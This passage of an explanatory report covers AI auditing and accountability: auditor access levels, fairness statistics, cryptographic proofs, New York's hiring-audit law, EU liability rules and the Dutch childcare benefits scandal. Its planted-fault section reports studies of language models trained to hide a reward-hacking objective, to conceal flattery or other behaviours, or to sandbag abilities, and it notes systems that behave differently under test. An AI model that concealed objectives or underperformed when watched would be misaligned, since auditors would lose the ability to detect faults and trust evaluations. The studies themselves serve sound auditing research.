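| Scoping | Clarify the system's purpose and whom it could harm | Ethical review; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Identify the people involved and interview them; start a list of possible failures | Stakeholder map; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the development team has produced the required paperwork | Checklist; descriptions of the model and its data |
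| Testing | Try to make the system fail; rank risks by likelihood and severity | Test results; risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and recommend changes | Plan for repairs; design history; summary report |

The auditors write the ethical review and the checklist, the product team describes the model and data, and both work on the repair plan. The idea of a design history comes from the medical device industry, where manufacturers must keep a file on how they developed each product. An AI system's design history should let a reader reconstruct the main decisions.

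Raji and colleagues illustrate the process with two imaginary clients. One wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. At the mapping stage, the auditors realise that a false alarm could separate a family and that a missed case could lead to a child's death. The company may cancel the project. The auditors also find risks in the other client's seemingly harmless request for photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. The booths could exclude people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people, and only about a fifth of the faces in the training data belong to people over 46. The auditors might recommend more varied data and a way for customers to decline the automatic trigger.

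The clients are imaginary, so the examples illustrate what the auditors would ask, but not how well the process works. The process also leaves the company to decide how much worse a model may perform for one group than for others.

Internal auditors can usually see more than outsiders, and see it earlier. But in the audits Raji and colleagues describe, the auditors test a product against principles the company chose, and they share the company's interest in a good result. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that such audits risk becoming "acts of reputation management". Verma and colleagues add that companies rarely tell outsiders what their internal audits found, and that the public doesn't regard these audits as independent.

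### What each level of access can reveal

External auditors depend on what the company lets them see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. White-box access opens up the model's internal numbers and lets the auditor retrain it, while grey-box access covers only some of its inner workings. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for access to everything around the model, including its training data, code and documentation. For the bank's model, the levels would differ as follows:

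| Access | What it can reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Unequal scores and other failures on the inputs tried | Failures on other inputs; causes |
| Model internals | Whether the model represents gender; abilities that appear only after retraining | Why the developers built it this way |
| Training data | Where a bias may have come from; illegal or copyrighted material | What the model learned from the data |
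| Staff and records | Who chose the cut-off; problems the bank already knew about | Anything that nobody wrote down or admits |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because nobody can try every input. Suppose an auditor takes 3,000 real applications at random, changes only the applicant's gender in each, and no score changes. When *n* random cases produce no failures, a standard statistical rule lets the auditor be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is one in a thousand. That is useful, but the test could easily have missed a fault that affects one applicant in 5,000. It also couldn't detect whether the system uses postcodes as a proxy for ethnicity, because the auditor changed only gender.

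Access to a model's internals can support broader conclusions than queries alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to its users' politics. With queries, the auditor can only collect examples of the model doing so or not. With access to the internals, the auditor can check whether the model represents a user's politics at all. If no classifier could predict from the model's internal numbers whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to users' politics. These methods are still imperfect, though, and researchers have not managed to analyse large models thoroughly.

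*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any type of model and reduces some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, because a minimum need not be sufficient. But the paper also says black-box audit results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong, because a company can give the auditor a different version from the one its customers use, or build a system that behaves differently under test. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars behaved differently during tests.

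Companies object that giving auditors deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses on the company's servers without copying the model, or having them work on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors already do, under confidentiality agreements. They also point out that AI companies regularly try to recruit one another's researchers, who may take more know-how to a competitor than an auditor would.

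### Experiments with planted faults

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows how many faults the system has, so it is hard to tell whether the auditors did well. Researchers have addressed this by planting a fault and asking auditors to look for it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high ratings from the automated scoring systems used in training, even by exploiting those systems' errors, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and its training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Casper and colleagues would have predicted this, but there were only four teams, and the successful ones had both kinds of extra access, so the result doesn't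 establish which kind mattered.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

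With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, which had a second AI model write many varied prompts for the model under investigation, raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. These tools didn't use the model's internals, but they allowed more than an ordinary chat window does, such as setting the first words of the model's answer.

Tools that examined or altered a model's internals were less useful. On the easier models they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the harder ones they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One of these tools, meant to make models more honest, led them to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

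This result does not necessarily contradict Casper and colleagues, because the experiment measured what one agent achieved with the tools, not how much information the internals contained. The agent often used its tools badly, and it never tried one simple tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and much stronger models have since been released. A better auditor might learn more from the same access.

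The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even these models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults develop naturally, because training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves recognisable traces.

Human auditors have struggled too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an experiment led by AISI, auditors could not reliably tell normal models from models that concealed some of their abilities. They did somewhat better once they could train the models, but still misjudged most of them. The experiment had one team of auditors and few models, so it can't provide a general error rate.

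These results affect how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and the auditor's methods find such faults 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance of a fault is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.42}{0.20 \times 0.42 + 0.80} \approx 9.5\%$$

With a detection rate of 22.2%, the probability of a fault would still be about 16% after an audit that found none, so the audit would hardly have changed the estimate. Auditors could make their reports much more informative by stating how often their methods find planted faults.

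### What a ratio can establish

An auditor who only compares outcomes has an easier task but can still claim too much. Suppose the bank approves 48 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men. The women's approval rate divided by the men's is 0.48/0.60 = 0.80. The auditor borrows a threshold from US employment law, where a ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The bank just passes, but with one fewer woman approved, the ratio would be 0.78 and the bank would fail.

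If the question is only what happened to these 200 applicants, 0.80 is exact. But the regulator probably wants to know how the model tends to treat women and men, and for that purpose the 200 applicants are a sample. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio is

$$\exp\left(\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-p_1}{n_1p_1}+\frac{1-p_2}{n_2p_2}}\right)$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the approval rates for women and men, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants. Larger groups make the square root smaller and the interval narrower:

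| | 100 women and 100 men | 2,000 women and 2,000 men |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 48 | 960 |
| Men approved | 60 | 1,200 |
| Ratio | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 95% interval | 0.62 to 1.04 | 0.755 to 0.848 |

The small audit's result is compatible with a serious disadvantage for women and with none at all, so its auditor can report the observed gap but cannot conclude that the model treats women worse or that it treats them equally. The large audit rules out equal approval rates with reasonable confidence, but it doesn't establish whether the underlying ratio is above or below 0.80, because its interval extends to both sides of that limit. An auditor who reports only "pass" in either case is hiding this uncertainty.

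The problem is worse for small minorities. If the bank approved 5 of 10 applicants from one ethnic group and 60 of 100 from another, the ratio would be 0.83, with an interval of roughly 0.44 to 1.58, so the bank could pass or fail such a test almost by chance.

Neither audit can explain the gap. The women may have had lower incomes on average, or the model may have penalised career breaks. Whether either explanation would justify the difference is a legal and moral question. Equal approval rates wouldn't prove fairness either, since the women who applied might have had better repayment records than the men.

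### Proving a property without showing the model

An auditor normally needs the applicants' data to calculate the ratio and the model to check the scores. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

As Scaramuzza and colleagues explain, the company first translates its calculation into a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. The proof then concerns an equation:

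$$C(x, w) = y$$

*C* is the circuit, *x* is the public input, *w* is the secret and *y* is the public output. For the bank, *x* could be a test application, *w* the model's weights and *y* the score. The bank proves that it knows weights that turn this application into this score, and the auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights. If the bank has published a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved model, it can also prove that the weights match the fingerprint, which prevents it from secretly using another model for the test.

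Toreini, Mehrnezhad and Van Moorsel (2023), in *Verifiable Fairness*, apply such proofs to ratios like the one above. For each applicant, the company encrypts three yes-or-no facts: whether she belongs to the protected group, what the correct decision would have been, and what the model decided. There are eight possible combinations. The company publishes a code for each applicant and proves that it contains one of the eight, without revealing which. The code for applicant *i* is

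$$c_i = g^{x_i y_i} \cdot g^{p_i}$$

where *g* is a public number, *x*ᵢ is a random secret key and *p*ᵢ stands for the combination. The number *y*ᵢ is the sum of the keys of all earlier applicants minus the sum of the keys of all later ones. When someone multiplies all the codes together, every product of two keys therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the keys cancel out:

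$$\prod_i c_i = g^{\sum_i p_i}$$

Only the total of the *p*ᵢ remains. For 200 applicants, the eight combinations have the values 1, 256, 65,536 and so on, each 256 times the one before. No combination can occur more than 200 times, so the counts can't overlap in the total, much like the digits of a number. From this total, anyone can recover how many women and men the model approved and calculate the ratio, but nobody learns the decision about any one applicant.

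The proof can't establish that the encrypted facts are true. Toreini and colleagues assume that the company submits honest data, and concede that the company could falsify the correct decisions to make its model look fairer. They suggest that the auditor could supply test cases with decisions that the company doesn't control. That would help, but if the bank calculates the ratio from its own records, it could still leave out 300 women it had refused, and the cryptography would still work. An auditor therefore still needs access to original records to check where the data came from. The proof also doesn't show that the bank uses the same model for its customers, or that 0.80 is a sensible limit.

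Proofs for large models can require a lot of computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, where secrecy and certainty matter most. For a constant stream of outputs, a company could generate proofs for only a random sample, which takes much less computation but provides a statistical guarantee instead of a complete one.

### New York's compulsory audits

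New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains that employers must also publish a summary with the ratios for different groups and notify candidates. The requirements have applied since 5 July 2023, and penalties start at $500.

Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen audits published in the first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices.

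This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Employers largely judge for themselves whether their tools do so. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. An employer with a worse result could stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it, so the published audits may give too favourable a picture.

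The city relied heavily on complaints to enforce the law, but candidates can't easily complain about a tool if they don't know that an employer used it. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, found that this approach wasn't working well. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

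The required measurements also have weaknesses. For tools that give candidates a score, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show in *Local Law 144* that this measure can miss bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. If half the women and half the men score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if men hold all the top 20 places, an employer that interviews only the top 20 would interview no women.

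In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected audits carried out under the law and built software to automate such audits. The problems they report include the reliability of the data and the inclusion of demographic groups. Some auditors assess more than the ratios. The criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also cover how the employer governs the tool and assesses its risks, because a purely mathematical test may miss discriminatory outcomes.

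This evidence suggests that an audit requirement needs a public list of the tools in use, or at least of the employers that consider themselves exempt. The city could then investigate missing audits without waiting for a candidate to complain. The evidence does not show whether the law reduced discrimination.

### Auditing frontier developers

The largest AI companies run many models at once and change them frequently, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing the whole company. An accurate audit of a company's best-known model could still miss a riskier model that only employees use. The result could also go out of date within days if the company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool. The paper therefore proposes that audit findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

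The proposal has four levels of assurance:

| Level | Duration | Main access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | Finds some errors but relies heavily on the company's statements |
| 2, moderate | At least months | Some model internals, safety documents, records of decisions, staff from several departments | Finds more errors but may miss deliberate deception |
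| 3, high | Several years | Internals of all models and authority to examine any area | Addresses possible deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | Can rule out significant deception |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the end of 2025, existing practice reached level 1 at best. They count a review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, as one of the first such audits. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models could sabotage the company's work. Most outside evaluators could only query models, and the evaluations were one-off and voluntary. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

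The levels are useful because they show a reader what an auditor did not rule out. But they are a proposal, and nobody has shown that auditors at level 2 find more serious problems than those at level 1. Some contributors also work for organisations that evaluate AI models or test products and could gain business if such audits became normal. The proposal may still be sound, but this conflict of interest is a reason to want trials that someone else designs.

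### An early test of third-party assurance

Trials on smaller systems have begun. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish audits, which in their usage mainly check outcomes after release, from assurance, which also examines the development process and can take place at any stage. They wrote interview questions for everyone from company leaders to the people a system affects, and a rubric that grades each stage of development from "lagging" to "industry-leading". One of their four possible overall verdicts is that the assessor had too little access to judge, which is a good idea because an assessor in that position should not have to choose between a pass and a fail.

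The researchers tried the method on two systems. One labelled business documents for a large private firm, which had already shut it down. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed 11 people who had worked on or with these systems and asked six experts for their opinion of the method.

The interviews revealed problems that querying the models could not have found. At the private firm, leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, a user wanted to know how the housing tool affected people but had no way to find out. Staff had left both projects and taken knowledge with them, which is a good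 reason to start such assessments early.

Kim and colleagues present this as exploratory evidence. They applied their own method and did not examine the systems' data, performance or documentation in these trials. They also did not test whether the method led anyone to improve a system. The accounting firm PwC sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work, and accounting firms would be obvious candidates to sell AI assurance.

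The trial's least encouraging finding was that one expert, a company lawyer, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The lawyer's reasons were that internal teams already know the business and an outside assessment takes time and money. If that view is typical, voluntary assurance will mostly attract companies that expect to do well.

### Who pays the auditor?

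Even a company that agrees to an audit usually chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI would be especially exposed to this problem because there are so few companies to audit, and an auditor that loses one may lose a large part of its income.

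Evaluators can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. They need the companies' permission to see unreleased models and internal documents, and a company could refuse it next time if their report is harsh. Even a charity that accepts no payment from AI companies could therefore have a reason to soften its criticism.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want an oversight body, similar to the one for auditors of US public companies, that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Finally, they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

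The bank's regulator could instead choose the auditor and charge the bank a fee, so that the bank couldn't dismiss an auditor whose findings it disliked. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose well, and a regulator that had approved the model earlier might not want an audit to find faults in it either. Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money when a system causes damage they have covered. But an insurer may care little about a refused applicant who has no claim for compensation.

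Even an independent audit can give false assurance if people think the result means more than it does. Financial auditors have long had this problem, because the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while the auditors' task is more modest. Suppose the bank passes the test of approval rates and puts "independently audited AI" on its website. The refused applicant might conclude that an expert had checked the accuracy of scores like hers and decide not to complain, which would leave her worse off than if there had been no audit.

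The bank could prevent this by publishing what the auditor tested, which version of the model was used, what access the auditor had and how long the result is valid. The notice on its website would be less impressive: "An auditor chosen by our regulator studied 4,000 decisions by version 3 of our model. We approved women about four-fifths as often as men. The auditor did not examine the reason for this or check individual scores."

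## Who answers when several organisations built the system?

Suppose the refused applicant learns that the four missed payments on her file belong to another woman with the same name, whose records a data company had merged with hers. With a correct file she would have scored 640 points and got the loan. She complains to the bank, which refers her to the vendor. The vendor truthfully replies that its model worked correctly on the data it received, and the data company, also truthfully, replies that it does not make lending decisions.

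### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning has made all four harder to overcome.

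"Many hands" means that so many people contribute to a system that it's hard to find the one whose fault caused a harm. This was already true of ordinary software, which teams assemble from other people's components. Machine learning adds people who choose the data, define the task, pick the model and monitor it after release. Many developers also start from a model trained by another company, which had many contributors of its own. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through this chain as a solvable technical challenge.

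The second barrier is the habit of treating errors as inevitable. Programmers used to excuse mistakes as bugs, and with machine learning they have a better excuse because some error is normal. If the vendor's model correctly predicts repayment for 94% of applicants and the bank handles 50,000 applications a year, the model will get 3,000 of them wrong while performing as advertised. The vendor can attribute any single mistake to the expected 6%, and if the error rate rises to 10%, it can call the extra errors a bug.

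People can also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting, or they can blame mathematics. When journalists reported racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, its vendor replied that different definitions of fairness are incompatible and pointed to one under which no bias appeared. The definitions do conflict, but somebody still chose which one the tool should meet. Likewise, the 6% error rate is a property of the model, but the vendor decided it was low enough to sell the model.

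Finally, companies claim strong property rights in their systems and disclaim liability for them. They refuse audits on grounds of trade secrecy, and their terms of service leave the losses with the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports, for example, that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses of their AI agents.

None of these barriers is inevitable. Cooper and colleagues point out that computer scientists could have dismissed unfair predictions as an unavoidable result of biased data. Many instead developed training methods to cope with such data, which made biased data a less acceptable excuse.

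### Who knows what in the credit chain

In the credit example, the knowledge needed to prevent the mistake and the power to act on it belong to different parties:

| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What it may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data seller | How it matched payment records to people | Accuracy and corrections | Wrong records, to the applicant and the data protection authority |
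| Model developer | How it trained the model, and the model's weaknesses | The model's design | Whatever it promised the vendor |
| Vendor | How the model performs as a credit score | The finished product, its instructions and updates | Its duties as provider, to a regulator; its contract, to the bank |
| Bank | Why it wanted a score, who complained, who repaid | The cut-off, staffing, and whether to use the model at all | Its refusals, to its supervisor and the courts |
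| Loan officer | The applicant's own file and what she said | Whether to question the score | Their own conduct, to the bank |

Suppose the data seller knew that its matching often failed for common surnames. It could have told the vendor, which could have added a check on dates of birth. The bank could have asked about matching errors before it bought the model. The loan officer could have noticed an address where the applicant had never lived. Any one of the four could have prevented the refusal, so each can blame the other three.

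The loan officer who deals with the applicant knows least about the data, and the data seller, who knows most about it, will probably never hear of her. The bank is the best place for her to start, because it made the decision and its contracts let it question its suppliers. But it can pass on only what those suppliers are obliged to tell it.

For language models, Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish providers of the model, integrators who add tools and instructions, deployers who put the system into use, and overseers. Providers and deployers can both change the system after release, so the version a regulator inspects may differ from the one running a week later. An investigator therefore has to find out who built the system and who had changed what by the date of the harm.

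### Article 25: making information follow responsibility

The EU AI Act is meant to match responsibility with knowledge. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a developer sells a vendor a model that predicts which customers will respond to payment reminders, and the vendor turns it into a credit-scoring system. The vendor now has all of a provider's duties, but the developer still has most of the information needed to fulfil them.

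The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that also postponed the high-risk duties, spelled out what the developer owes the vendor in this situation. The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but has to cooperate closely with the new one. Where relevant, it must:

- hand over enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies with the Act
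- disclose known limitations and failure modes
- give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The middle duty would have helped the applicant most, because a warning about common surnames might have kept her application from being refused. The amendment also made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For credit scoring, Article 25 applies from 2 December 2027.

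The original provider owes none of this, however, if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. It's fair to protect a developer whose customer ignores such a condition, but the condition takes only one sentence, and a cautious lawyer might put it in every contract. A vendor that changed the system anyway would have a provider's duties without the original provider's information, and the people its system scored would bear part of the risk.

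Another paragraph of Article 25 may help the vendor. Under it, the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for that system must agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. This paragraph doesn't contain the exception, so the vendor could argue that it still applies to the developer. It exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. It also doesn't list data, so a data seller might argue that it doesn't have to sign anything, though its data could count as a service or component.

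Businesses owe all these duties to each other. Article 25 therefore gives the applicant no right to see the list of known failure modes, even if her own surname would trigger one of them.

The same problem exists inside a single large company, where it may be unclear which manager answers for a risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models therefore has companies allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the company must describe the allocation in its safety framework and give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. An outsider would then at least know whom to question.

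### Liability without proof of fault

Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability as another way around the problem of many hands, because it does not require finding the person at fault. A company that is well placed to prevent a harm must compensate the victim even if nobody proves that it was careless. The company then bears the cost of bad luck instead of the victim, so it has a reason to take more care.

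The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, follows this approach and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Suppose a company sells an app that recommends insulin doses, built on another developer's model, and a user is hospitalised after taking far too high a dose. She can sue the app's maker, and also the developer if its model caused the defect. Either may have to pay the full amount and then recover a share from the other. If the developer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative. No contract with the user can exclude this liability.

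She would still have to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The evidence is mostly in the companies' hands, so the directive helps her in several steps:

1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as the app's recommendation and her hospital records.
2. At her request, the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets but doesn't have to accept them as a reason for silence.
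3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective.
4. If the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.
5. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

The court can also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology is so complicated that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

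The penalty for withholding evidence is the most useful of these rules, but a company only has to disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal". On a literal reading, a company that never kept logs has nothing to withhold, so the presumption in step 3 wouldn't apply. The user could still rely on the rule about excessive difficulty, or on a safety rule that required the logs. Even so, the directive works much better where another law has already made companies keep records.

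The directive won't help the applicant who was refused a loan. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, if the property or data weren't for professional use. A refused loan by itself is none of these. According to ActuIA, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

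The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims but later withdrew it. The politician Brando Benifei discussed the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Members of the European Parliament now disagree about whether to revive such rules. One Green member, quoted in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), argued that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison doesn't quite fit, because the existing directive already covers exploding chargers. The case for new rules depends on people like the loan applicant, who lose money or an opportunity and can't easily show whose fault it was.

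Strict liability also doesn't produce accountability in Bovens's sense. A company can compensate a victim without explaining to anyone what went wrong, and it may settle early to avoid disclosing its test results.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and reclaims the money if they weren't entitled to it. During the 2010s the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. After a small irregularity, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, it could reclaim a whole year's benefit. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

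A self-learning model scored applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The staff couldn't see why an application had scored high, so they couldn't have told the parent. The model was not the only cause of the scandal, because investigators also targeted all the clients of certain childminding agencies. The ruinous debts came from the repayment rules, which would have applied even if the model had been fair.

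The state held the important records, including the scores, the nationality data and a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the tax administration, wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Meanwhile, parents who asked for their own files received pages of blacked-out text.

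Several forums dealt with the scandal, with very different powers:

| Forum | What it can compel | What it can impose | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Ombudsman | Cooperation from public bodies | Nothing binding | Urged compensation for 232 families in August 2017 |
| Council of State, a high administrative court | The file of a case before it | Reversal of a decision | Accepted the harsh repayment rules until October 2019 |
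| Parliament | Testimony under oath | Dismissal of a government | Its committee found "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020; the government resigned in January 2021 |
| Data protection authority | Records and access to systems | Orders and fines | Found unlawful use of nationality data in July 2020; imposed fines of €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022 |
| The Hague District Court | Evidence in a case before it | Damages | Held the state liable for harm to a victim's children, in a judgment published in November 2026 |

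The Ombudsman identified the injustice early but could only make recommendations. The Council of State could have stopped the repayments but upheld them for two more years. The matter reached a forum with the power and willingness to act only because journalists and a few persistent members of parliament brought it there.

The sanctions were also weaker than they look. The government resigned two months before an election that was due anyway, and the same prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next government. The fines moved money from one part of the state to another. Compensation mattered more to the parents, and it has been slow. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of it. Officials had finished nearly all the individual assessments by the end of 2025, according to the government's progress report, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m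 juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). But many parents are still waiting for additional damages. The foundation that handles much of this work completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 a month to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

The authorities also took some of the victims' children into care. The government had promised to review all these children's files, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that it won't do so for now. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), have asked the state secretary about the judgment in the children's favour, which came more than nine years after Palmen's memo.

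The compensation scheme has also had an accountability problem. The ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each €30,000 or more, according to research by the newspaper NRC, summarised in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). These payments total at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had again ignored internal warnings, and the error delayed help for the real victims. The ministry isn't asking for the money back, which is understandable given how the scandal began.

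### What a forum can compel

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about recent safety incidents. According to a source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each demand was more than 50 pages long and also asked about safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

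The FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands for documents, while researchers who want the same documents can only request them. These demands are a way to collect evidence and don't establish wrongdoing. The FTC's power to punish is narrower, because it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice unless the company has broken an existing rule or order. It can obtain an order that governs the company's conduct for years, and seek fines if the company violates it. The FTC's remit also determines what it can ask about. A company that promised customers a safe product is easier to accuse of deception than one that published frank warnings, even if both had the same incident.

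The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has broader powers over the systems it supervises. Under the amended AI Act, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to explain its system or preserve documents. If a company doesn't comply, the Office can charge it up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, that is about €1.4 million a day. The Office must also publish its decisions on breaches and the penalties it imposes.

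But the Office mainly has these powers when one company or corporate group developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If a vendor builds a hiring tool on another company's model, the Commission supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. National authorities also supervise the bank's credit model. When more organisations share the work, more regulators may have to share the investigation, and each may see only part of the evidence. The law requires them to cooperate, but this takes time. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

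### Do human reviewers take the blame?

A company can also avoid responsibility by claiming that someone misused its system, when in fact the instructions or design were unclear or misleading. Cooper and colleagues call this "the human user as scapegoat". Their example is Tesla, which sold a driving feature called Autopilot and blamed drivers after accidents. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb blame that would otherwise fall on the system.

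The loan officer, who had two minutes per case, is an obvious candidate to be held accountable, even though nothing on the screen showed that the data seller had merged two records.

Reviewers sometimes deserve blame. A loan officer who had an hour and ignored the applicant's proof that the payments weren't hers would share responsibility for the refusal. If reviewers never had to answer for anything, they would have little reason to read the file. But how much blame they deserve depends on what they could see and do. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature on language models often calls for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule the system. A bank that can't answer those questions about its own loan officers has no good basis for blaming them.

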